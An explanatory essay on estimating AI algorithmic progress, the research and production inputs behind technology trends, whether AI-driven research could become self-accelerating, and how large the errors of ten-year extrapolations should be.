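Rerunning old AI methods at today's scale would be very expensive, so most researchers estimate algorithmic progress from published results. They calculate how much of the improvement extra training compute should explain and attribute the rest to software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore causes an error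 in the estimate for software.

The older estimates cluster around a threefold gain each year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu studied image recognition in 2022, and Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives their result as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold, with an 80% interval of 1.8 to 6. For language models, the standard reference is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who analysed how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 for that study, which is wider than the original interval because it uses updated data.

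The 2024 study also assumed that all laboratories had equally good software in any given year. If the laboratories with the best methods in fact had the smallest budgets, the fitted model would understate the effect of computation and overstate the effect of the passage of time. If they had the largest budgets, the error would be reversed.

Another difficulty is that standard tests, or benchmarks, soon become too easy, so few of them cover a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model $m$ a capability $c_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and fitted

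$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(c_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Many of the 179 models have scores on several benchmarks, so the 1,324 scores together place easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale. On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 2.65.

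To separate software from computation, they assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

$$c_m = k \ln F_m + q_m$$

The slope $k$ is the capability that extra computation adds, and $q_m$ is the quality of model $m$'s software. If $q$ rises by $\Delta q$ in a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta q/k}$. Estimating $k$ requires models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series. Their average $k$ was 0.168. Among the most capable models, software quality rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, each year.

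The estimate is extremely sensitive to $k$ because $k$ is in the denominator of an exponent. The first Llama family implies a fivefold yearly gain, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. With the error of each fit included, the yearly gain ranges from a factor of 1, meaning no progress, to a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to leave it out. They also tracked the models with the best software, instead of the most capable ones, and got a ninefold yearly gain, with a range of 3 to 40. Over ten years, a sixfold yearly gain compounds to a factor of 60 million, and the range of 1 to 50 compounds to between 1 and $10^{17}$.

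*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, late October 2026) found that existing estimates still differ by an order of magnitude, despite more data. All of them largely leave out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Most of the computation behind that stage is secret. Ho's guess for all of training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. But he points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, don't look different enough to explain the millionfold gain that this rate implies.

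### How the gain depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual inventions behind the 2024 estimate, which they put at 22,000-fold over about ten years. They trained small language models, swapped single components for older versions, and measured how much more computation each model then needed. Most components made little difference. A better activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) raised training efficiency by 17%, and a better way to encode the order of words raised it by 44%. The largest of these gains, 87%, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network to a stable range before each layer's main calculation instead of after it.

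Switching from the older design to a modern one gave a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold. Some inventions evidently overlap in what they improve, so multiplying their individual gains overstates the total.

To explain the rest, Gundlach and colleagues compared two designs at several scales. The LSTM, which was standard until about 2017, reads text in order and carries forward a running summary. The Transformer, which underlies nearly all of today's language models, compares all the words in a passage with each other directly. For both designs the prediction error $L$ falls towards a floor of about 1.9 as training compute grows:

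$$L - 1.9 = A\,F^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal shows that the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with compute $F$ grows as $F^{0.093/0.067}$, or $F^{1.39}$. The Transformer's advantage grows as $F^{0.39}$, so it more than doubles with every tenfold increase in training compute. It rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold in the experiments. Extrapolation gives an advantage of 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and several hundredfold for those of 2023, even with no improvement to the Transformer.

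The other change whose benefit grows with scale is a better way to divide training compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. Two years later DeepMind researchers showed that model size and the amount of data should grow in equal proportion. Following the earlier recommendation wasted little compute in small training runs but a lot in large ones.

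| Source of gain, 2012 to 2023 | Factor at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else tested or taken from the literature | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The total is 2.1-fold a year. For a training run of $10^{16}$ FLOP, the gain over a decade might be only 20-fold. The hardware gains of 30% to 40% a year described earlier compound to between 14-fold and 29-fold over the same period, so at small scale software may have improved no faster than chips. The 20-fold figure leaves out better training data and better ways of splitting text into units. Even with generous allowances for both, Gundlach and colleagues put the small-scale gain below 100-fold.

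Their total for 2023 is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000, a gap they attribute to data and to inventions they did not test. The gap may be wider, because they quote the 2024 study's rate as 2.83-fold a year, which would give about 93,000 over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023.

The large-scale figures also rest on a very long extrapolation. The biggest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even with the measured results at $10^{16}$ FLOP held fixed. The finding that two changes dominate is more robust, since it held in every variation tested. Gundlach and colleagues may also understate how much of the gain depends on scale. Forethought's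 *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points to newer evidence on mixture-of-experts models, which switch on only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues counted these as a fixed twofold gain, but two later studies suggest gains of 7-fold or 20-fold at large scale.

The measured rate of software progress can depend on the baseline design, because some designs' advantages grow with scale. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM has grown with it. A series of ever larger models of one modern design therefore gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but keeps a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers. Both measurements are correct, and the design itself did not change during the series.

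Part of the apparent progress in software comes from growth in training compute and would stop if that growth stopped. Forethought used an earlier version of the Gundlach figures to calculate that efficiency doubled every 7 months with training compute growing as it actually did, but only every 13 months at a constant $10^{18}$ FLOP. Most of the progress at constant scale came from the switch to the Transformer, without which the doubling time would be much longer.

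### Data, hardware and double counting

An estimate made by subtracting the effect of computation from total progress includes the effects of both better algorithms and better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the two by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a representative public model design and a representative public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs had reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

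The early collection held web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The latest one drew on a scrape of the whole web, with a filter trained to pick out the text that improves a model most. Patel and Han found that the two kinds of gain were largely independent in their effect on scores, but they overlap heavily when measured in computation. Without overlap, the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold, but the joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

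That rate is about half the threefold rate in the 2024 study. Patel and Han themselves think it misses gains that appear only in larger models or with longer texts. However, the gains from better data may shrink at larger scale. A small model has limited capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost any text and may do worse if strict filtering means training on the same pages many times. Most of the collections were also selected from the same web scrape, which limits how much better selection can help. Exponential progress from data would need new sources, such as text written by other AI models.

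Software estimates can also include hardware gains. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that better algorithms and efficiency gave about a fourfold gain each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, suggests that this figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so the company uses only 40% of its theoretical speed, down from 60%. Engineers then write better code and bring the share back to 60%. This is a real 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider who multiplied the growth in chips by 1.5 would overstate the company's progress, because the share has only returned to its original level.

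Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. Nanochat, a compact training program by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, now reaches the same performance for $73, almost 600 times less. The same essay gives rough guesses for what contributed to the drop: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms, and 2.5 from closer tuning to the hardware. Its author has no experience of training language models, so the individual factors deserve little weight, though the hardware factor is the best supported. Excluding cheaper hardware reduces the yearly gain over seven years from about 2.5-fold to 1.9-fold.

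### Catching up and moving the frontier

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of MIRI (2025). Scher measured how quickly developers reduce the resources needed to reach a capability that some model has already shown. Frontier progress, the amount by which better software raises the best capability anyone can reach with given resources, is much harder to observe.

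Scher estimated how fast the computation needed to train a model to a given capability score has fallen, using scores from the company Artificial Analysis and estimates of training compute from Epoch AI. For each of a dozen score levels, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less computation than any before them. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and the average was nearly 60-fold a year when he gave more weight to the levels he trusted most.

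The individual lines vary widely. At one score level, the computation needed fell twofold a year. At the level just below, it fell nearly 30,000-fold a year, but that rate is based on six models released within seven months. Critics replied that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 set the starting points too high because their developers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. Overall, he expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

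Catching up is easier than going first for several reasons. Followers know that the goal is reachable, and often roughly how to reach it. They can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. But distillation only works if someone has already trained the large model, and the usual accounts leave out the compute used to do that. Later models may also do better on benchmarks because their developers aimed at those tests or because the questions had leaked into the training data. Reasoning models are harder still to compare, since they save on training compute partly by doing more computation each time someone uses them.

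A high rate of catch-up can't last long for any fixed result. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a leading open model of September 2025, took about $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it fell 16-fold a year, matching it in 2035 would take 3.5 trillion operations, which one of today's AI chips does in a few thousandths of a second. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each unit of text, so that would be enough to train a million-parameter model on the equivalent of four or five novels. A model that small could not hold the knowledge in DeepSeek's model. Even at sixfold a year, the compute needed in 2035 would be about what the toy models in the Gundlach experiments used.

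Each new capability prompts new efforts to make it cheaper, so catch-up can stay fast on average even though it must slow down for each individual result. The estimate is useful for judging how soon a capability will spread from the richest laboratories to others, but it is of very little use for predicting how capable the best model will be in ten years.

### Smooth lines and single jumps

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes algorithmic efficiency as having improved steadily and exponentially over the past decade. The main estimates, compounded over ten years, show how little that description settles:

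| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly factor | Ten-year factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Text prediction at $10^{16}$ FLOP | 1.35 | 20 |
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 90 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 220 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, growing scale | Text prediction on rising budgets, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1,700 |
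| The 2024 language-model study | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 33,000 |
| Ho and colleagues | Joint scale of 38 benchmarks | 6 | 60 million |
| Scher | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | $10^{12}$ to $6 \times 10^{17}$ |

Progress can also be very uneven even when the trend line is steady. On the Gundlach figures, 72% of a decade's progress came from one invention, the Transformer. The curve looks smooth because laboratories increased their budgets smoothly and gained a little more from the invention with each increase. A forecaster who extends such a line assumes either that budgets will keep growing at the same pace or that a similarly important invention will appear about once a decade, and one case in ten years is weak evidence for the second assumption.

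The counterargument is that progress comes in successive S-curves, so steady growth needs only a supply of new inventions. Grace saw mostly small steps in her six domains. Since 2023, reasoning models have brought another large gain, which Ho and a colleague estimate is equivalent to about ten times the training compute on some benchmarks. These models came just as gains from model design seemed to be running out. By the estimate in the sceptical essay of February 2026, improvements to the core learning algorithm, excluding the Transformer itself and data, amounted to less than tenfold between 2018 and 2026, or roughly 30% a year. But the essay's list of improvements leaves out reasoning because its author saw no good way to express that as a gain in efficiency.

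The right rate of software progress for a ten-year projection depends on how fast training budgets grow. If they keep growing as they have, past experience supports a gain of two- to threefold a year on text prediction, with faster but far less certain gains on benchmarks. If budgets stay fixed, the experiments support a gain nearer 1.4- to 1.6-fold a year, probably more once post-training is included. Forecasters can multiply a threefold software gain by a separate forecast of budget growth only if that growth is about as fast as it was when researchers measured the gain. If budgets grow more slowly, forecasters need to use a smaller software gain too.

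## The research effort and production behind the trends

Hardware progress, like software progress, depends on growing inputs, though this is easier to miss with hardware. A trend can be straight on a logarithmic scale because the effort behind it is also growing exponentially. If chip makers need more researchers for each doubling of transistor counts, anyone who extends Moore's law by ten years is assuming that the number of researchers will keep growing during that time.

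### Eighteen times the research for the same rate

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the research behind Moore's law between 1971 and 2014. They added up the research and development (R&D) spending of the main chip firms and divided each year's total by the pay of skilled workers, so that rising salaries would not look like rising effort. This gives an "effective" number of researchers. It rose more than 18-fold, or about 7% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. They then applied a simple identity:

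$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{effective number of researchers}$$

Because the growth rate stayed the same while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. It halved about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues report similar declines in farming and medicine, and estimate that the American economy has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

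In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) object that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Bloom and colleagues also used a different unit for medicine, counting years of life saved rather than percentage gains.

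In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and colleagues say that ideas have no natural unit and that their claim is about exponential growth. If growing research effort produces only linear gains, as in life expectancy, then exponential growth is even harder to achieve. This answer is enough for a forecaster extending an exponential trend, who needs to know whether constant effort can sustain a constant percentage gain. Guzey and colleagues accept that the choice of unit makes no difference to that question.

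Their doubts about the 18-fold figure itself are more relevant. Much of the R&D at chip firms has nothing to do with chips; only about 10% of Intel's patents in the 2010s concerned semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues' own correction for this lowers the rise to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues halve that to 4-fold because some semiconductor research is about other products, such as solar cells and sensors. They then divide by four, assuming that the most gifted engineers moved to software, which leaves no rise.

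Bloom and colleagues reply that dividing spending by wages already adjusts for differences in talent, since weaker researchers earn less. But pay may be only loosely related to talent. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, just 22% more than the average male graduate.

The correction to 8-fold growth, or about 5% a year, is well founded. The later steps are guesses. Guzey and colleagues offer them as a hypothetical exercise, and they too find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. Even if the industry has to hire more people because the best have left, the trend still depends on growing effort.

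A decline in research productivity within one field is weaker evidence of a decline across technology as a whole, because new fields keep opening. Bloom and colleagues tested for a general decline using total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital do not explain. Guzey and colleagues point out that American productivity by this measure fell about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the transistor count of Intel's chips rose from 3,500 to 134,000. The evidence for a general decline is therefore weaker than the evidence for a decline in chip research.

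### What happens when research effort stops growing

The identity above does not explain why productivity falls. Economists usually explain it with a growth equation, which can be written as

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of the technology, $\dot A$ its increase per year, $L$ the number of researchers and $c$ a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If $\beta$ is positive, each percentage gain is harder than the last.

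The economist Paul Romer's well-known 1990 model in effect set $\beta$ to zero, so a constant number of researchers could sustain the same growth rate forever, and twice as many would double it. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, objected in 1995 that research effort had risen greatly without growth speeding up in this way. Romer later agreed that the model needed some kind of diminishing returns.

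With $\beta$ above zero, growth stays constant only if $L^\lambda$ rises as fast as $A^\beta$. Writing $g_A$ and $g_L$ for the growth rates of technology and researchers (as natural logarithms of the yearly factors), that means

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_L$$

The growth rate of transistor counts, $g_A$, is 0.347 and that of research effort, $g_L$, is 0.067, so each 1% rise in research effort went with a rise of about 5% in transistor counts.

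Now suppose that hiring stops and $L$ stays fixed. The researchers go on making discoveries, but each one makes the next harder. Solving the equation gives the growth rate $t$ years later:

$$g_A(t) = \frac{g_A(0)}{1+\lambda\,g_L\,t}$$

where $g_L$ is the rate at which research effort used to grow. With $\lambda = 1$, Moore's law would slow down as follows:

| Years after hiring stops | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Total gain | Total gain if hiring had continued |
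|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 2.0 years | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 23% | 3.3 years | 14 | 32 |
| 20 | 16% | 4.7 years | 81 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 12% | 6.0 years | 297 | 32,768 |

A complete stop in hiring would roughly halve the gain over one decade and cut the gain over three decades a hundredfold. Using the 8-fold estimate of research growth instead of the 18-fold one raises the first decade's gain only from 14 to 17.

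AI software progress would slow much more if research inputs stopped growing, because those inputs have grown far faster than 7% a year. Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that the staff of leading AI laboratories grows two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They assume that overall research effort and algorithmic efficiency both tripled each year, so a 1% rise in effort went with only a 1% rise in efficiency. If the inputs stopped growing, software progress would fall from threefold to 1.7-fold a year within twelve months, according to the same equation with $\lambda = 1$. The gain over ten years would be 12-fold instead of 59,049-fold.

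That figure is only a rough guide, because nobody has measured the two exponents separately with any precision. If $\lambda$ were a half and the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ stayed the same, the ten-year gain would be 42-fold. Either gain is far smaller than the straight line predicts.

### Wright's law

Production can play the same part as research. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the labour cost of building an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. With $C$ for the cost of one unit, $Q$ for cumulative production and $C_1$ for the cost of the first unit, Wright's law is

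$$C = C_1\,Q^{-w}$$

Each doubling of $Q$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling, $w$ is about 0.32.

Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at rate $r$, so that $Q = Q_0e^{rt}$. Substituting this into Wright's law gives

$$C = C_0\,e^{-wrt}$$

where $C_0$ is the cost at the start. Cost now falls exponentially with time, which is Moore's law in the broad sense that some authors use for any technology. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by about 10.6% a year. A forecaster who plotted it against the calendar would see a straight line and no sign that production had anything to do with it.

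In practice the two laws are hard to tell apart. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues studied 51 products and technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) and found that cumulative production mostly followed a fairly smooth exponential. The two laws therefore forecast about equally well, and only large swings in the growth of production would separate their forecasts.

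Wright's law and Moore's law predict different costs, however, if factories stop expanding. If yearly output in the example above stays constant from now on, cumulative production still rises, but in a straight line, so the next doubling takes 2.9 years, the one after that 5.8 years and the third 11.5. Under Wright's law, the cost falls by 38% over the next ten years, compared with 67% if output had kept growing. Under Moore's law, if it is treated as depending only on time, the cost falls by 67% in either case.

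Wright's law may have cause and effect partly reversed. Cheaper goods sell in larger numbers, so falling cost may drive production. Experience may also matter indirectly, by leading firms to expect large sales and so spend more on R&D. Lafond and colleagues also cite work on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. If production is a result of progress, slower production need not slow progress much.

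The growth equation avoids part of this difficulty because, with $\lambda = 1$, it is a kind of Wright's law with research in place of production. In that case, $A^\beta$ rises linearly with all the research ever done. Whether research or production drives progress, progress slows if that input stops growing exponentially.

Staff and factories can't grow faster than the economy forever. If the growth of chip research fell from 7% to 3% a year, the equation implies that the growth in transistor counts described by Moore's law would eventually slow to about 16% a year. The slowdown would be gradual, so transistor counts would still rise about 20-fold in the first decade, instead of 32-fold. The limit on research growth is therefore a strong reason to doubt a fifty-year extrapolation and a weaker reason to discount a ten-year one, at least for chips.

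### AI systems as researchers

All this assumes that research effort grows only as fast as laboratories can recruit and equip people. If AI systems can do research, a laboratory can run more copies of them, and each software improvement makes every copy better.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a loop would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up even though the number of people and the amount of computing stay fixed. Let $R$ be total research effort, $A$ algorithmic efficiency and $C$ AI capability. The acceleration occurs if

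$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times \varepsilon_{R,C}\times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the return to research, which is about 1 if effort and efficiency both triple each year. Each of the other terms is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The term $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much capability rises when algorithms improve, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how much research effort rises when capability increases.

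Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is built from benchmark scores using the method of Ho and colleagues. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must in turn roughly triple research effort, a rise of about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point in a model's score actually raises productivity by no more than about 9%. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, when coding tools gave little clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high because it comes from the workers' own impressions. It also comes from a survey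 about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

The comparison depends heavily on the rate of software progress. If algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as Ho guessed for all of training, while research effort tripled, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the estimate of 9%. At sixfold a year, the threshold is a little over 9%, almost equal to the estimate. The finding that AI research is not yet accelerating itself is therefore less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests.

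Fast progress is not proof of a self-sustaining feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models whether feedback from AI outweighs the rising difficulty of research. In the model, more productive researchers can speed up progress without changing which effect is stronger, and rising difficulty can end an acceleration that has already begun. Improvements that spread between organisations can also sustain an acceleration that none of them could sustain alone.

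Reports from the laboratories in 2026 show AI doing a rapidly growing share of their work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of Claude's code has become Anthropic's bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time at deciding what to do next in AI research, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

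In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028 the company aims to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as able to set its own research questions.

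It is less clear whether all this activity has made research much faster. In August, OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments than ever before, but they also had much more computing power, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed human intervention, and agents did little high-level planning. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 estimated their own productivity gain at 1.4- to 2-fold. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model, reports no sustained twofold acceleration.

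Large gains in coding can coexist with modest gains in research because of Amdahl's law. If a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

A researcher who spends half the day coding and gets a tool that does it ten times faster works only 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would only double the speed. The same arithmetic applies to the algorithms. If two necessary steps in training use equal amounts of computation, and AI cuts the computation for one of them a hundredfold, the total falls only by about half. Growth would speed up briefly and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other step.

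Anthropic has considered whether progress will stall because of S-curves or shortages of energy and chips. The Decoder reports that the company thinks this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. However, Sandberg and colleagues showed that early data contain almost no information about a ceiling.

### Computing power for experiments

Even a laboratory full of AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its R&D computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and the other 90% for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Chinese companies appear to divide their computing similarly.

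How much a laboratory gains from extra research labour depends on whether that labour can replace experiments. A 2024 estimate put salaries at roughly a third of the cost of developing leading models. A laboratory with ten times as much research labour and the same number of chips would increase its total research effort by a factor of $10^{1/3}$, or about 2.2, if labour could partly replace experiments and its effect matched its share of the cost. Total research effort would not rise at all if every idea needed a fixed amount of testing and the chips were already fully in use.

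On the milder of these assumptions, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would raise total research effort only 1.6-fold. Spread over 16 points of capability, that is about 3% per point, well below even the 7% threshold. This makes a self-sustaining acceleration up to mid-2026 unlikely, whichever estimate of software progress is right. But the gain per point may be much higher than this average for the latest models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that it found their work useful enough to justify the computing power.

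In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power by examining how laboratories responded to changes in the relative price of the two, but the result was inconclusive. Researchers also don't know whether experiments have to grow along with the training runs they are meant to improve. If the benefit of a new method can be seen only in a large model, clever researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips by running many small tests.

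Training compute could also be a limit. In the Gundlach experiments, the largest gains from better algorithms appeared only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues write an extreme version of this as $C = \min(A,T)\times T$, where $C$ is capability, $A$ is the level of algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms then raise capability only until $A$ reaches $T$, after which only a larger training run helps. They also give a reason to doubt this limit. Laboratories may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they expected ever larger budgets, and with fixed budgets they might have looked for different ones.

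Computing power for experiments probably limits the gain from AI researchers, but no one has a good estimate of how much. A laboratory could find out by randomly assigning its teams different amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the labour, which would cost less than using people.

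## How large the error of a ten-year extrapolation should be

Research budgets, factory output and computing power for experiments all affect how fast a technology improves, and nobody can forecast all of them ten years ahead. But forecasters can measure how wrong simple extrapolations have been in the past. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built a simple model of falling costs, used it to derive how large forecast errors should be, and checked the result against thousands of forecasts for 53 technologies.

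### Steady drift and random shocks

In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost moves each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year $t$, and the drift $\mu$ is the average yearly change in $y_t$. The shocks $n_t$ are normally distributed with mean zero, and their standard deviation $K$ is the volatility. This model is called a random walk with drift. It applies equally to performance per dollar, which doubles when the cost of a given performance halves.

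For instance, the 37% yearly gain of NVIDIA's best chips corresponds to a drift of 0.315. If the volatility were 0.2, the gain would be between 12% and 67% in about two years out of three.

With an ordinary fitted line, cost is expected to return to the line after a year of unexpectedly high cost. In a random walk, the setback is permanent, so forecasts start from the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short periods. Most cost records are too short for a formal test to distinguish between the two models.

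To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, they add $\tau$ times the estimated drift $\hat\mu$, which is the average of the last $m$ yearly changes. The forecast error then has two parts:

$$\text{error} = \tau(\mu-\hat\mu) + \sum_{i=1}^{\tau} n_{t+i}, \qquad \text{variance} = K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The term $\tau$ comes from future shocks. Each one adds $K^2$ to the variance, and because good and bad years partly cancel, the typical error from this source grows only with the square root of time. The term $\tau^2/m$ comes from misjudging the drift. An average of $m$ changes has a variance of $K^2/m$, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake in every future year, which multiplies the error by $\tau$ and its variance by $\tau^2$. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record, and in longer forecasts the misjudged drift adds more to the error than the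 shocks do.

Measuring more often does not improve the estimate of the drift, because the average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, and the values in between cancel out. Epoch AI's twelve quarters of chip sales therefore count as about three years of evidence. If shocks accumulate with a volatility of 0.2, the 90% range for a ten-year gain would run from about 6-fold to nearly 500-fold, instead of the 22-fold to 159-fold implied by Epoch's own interval.

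### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster has 15 yearly changes that average a 37% gain, with a volatility of 0.2 and no correlation between one year's shock and the next. The variance of a ten-year forecast is

$$0.2^2\left(10+\frac{10^2}{15}\right) = 0.667$$

so the standard deviation is 0.82. A 95% range normally extends 1.96 standard deviations either way. But the forecaster has also had to estimate the volatility from only 15 changes, and allowing for that means using the slightly wider Student t distribution, which raises the multiplier to 2.14. The range is then 1.75 either way on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 5.8.

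The central estimate of the ten-year gain is 23-fold, with a 95% range from about 4-fold (23/5.8) to about 134-fold (23 × 5.8). These limits correspond to steady growth of 15% and 63% a year. There is a 50% chance that the gain lies between 13-fold and 41-fold.

If the same 15 years of data scattered around a fitted line with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the forecaster treated the scatter as temporary noise, the 95% range would be much narrower, at about 13 to 42.

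### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with cost or price records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, plastics, beer and milk. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. For the rest they used hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past year as if later years were still unknown. Each forecast used only the six most recent years of data, or five yearly changes, and reached up to 20 years ahead. Using so few years made each forecast less accurate but let them make more forecasts, 6,391 in total.

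Forecast errors for beer and for memory chips are not directly comparable, because memory prices swing far more. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility and by the factor for the forecast's horizon. If the model is right, all the rescaled errors should follow the same Student t curve, whatever the technology or horizon. They also simulated many sets of cost records and made the same forecasts on each, to see how much deviation from that curve chance alone would cause.

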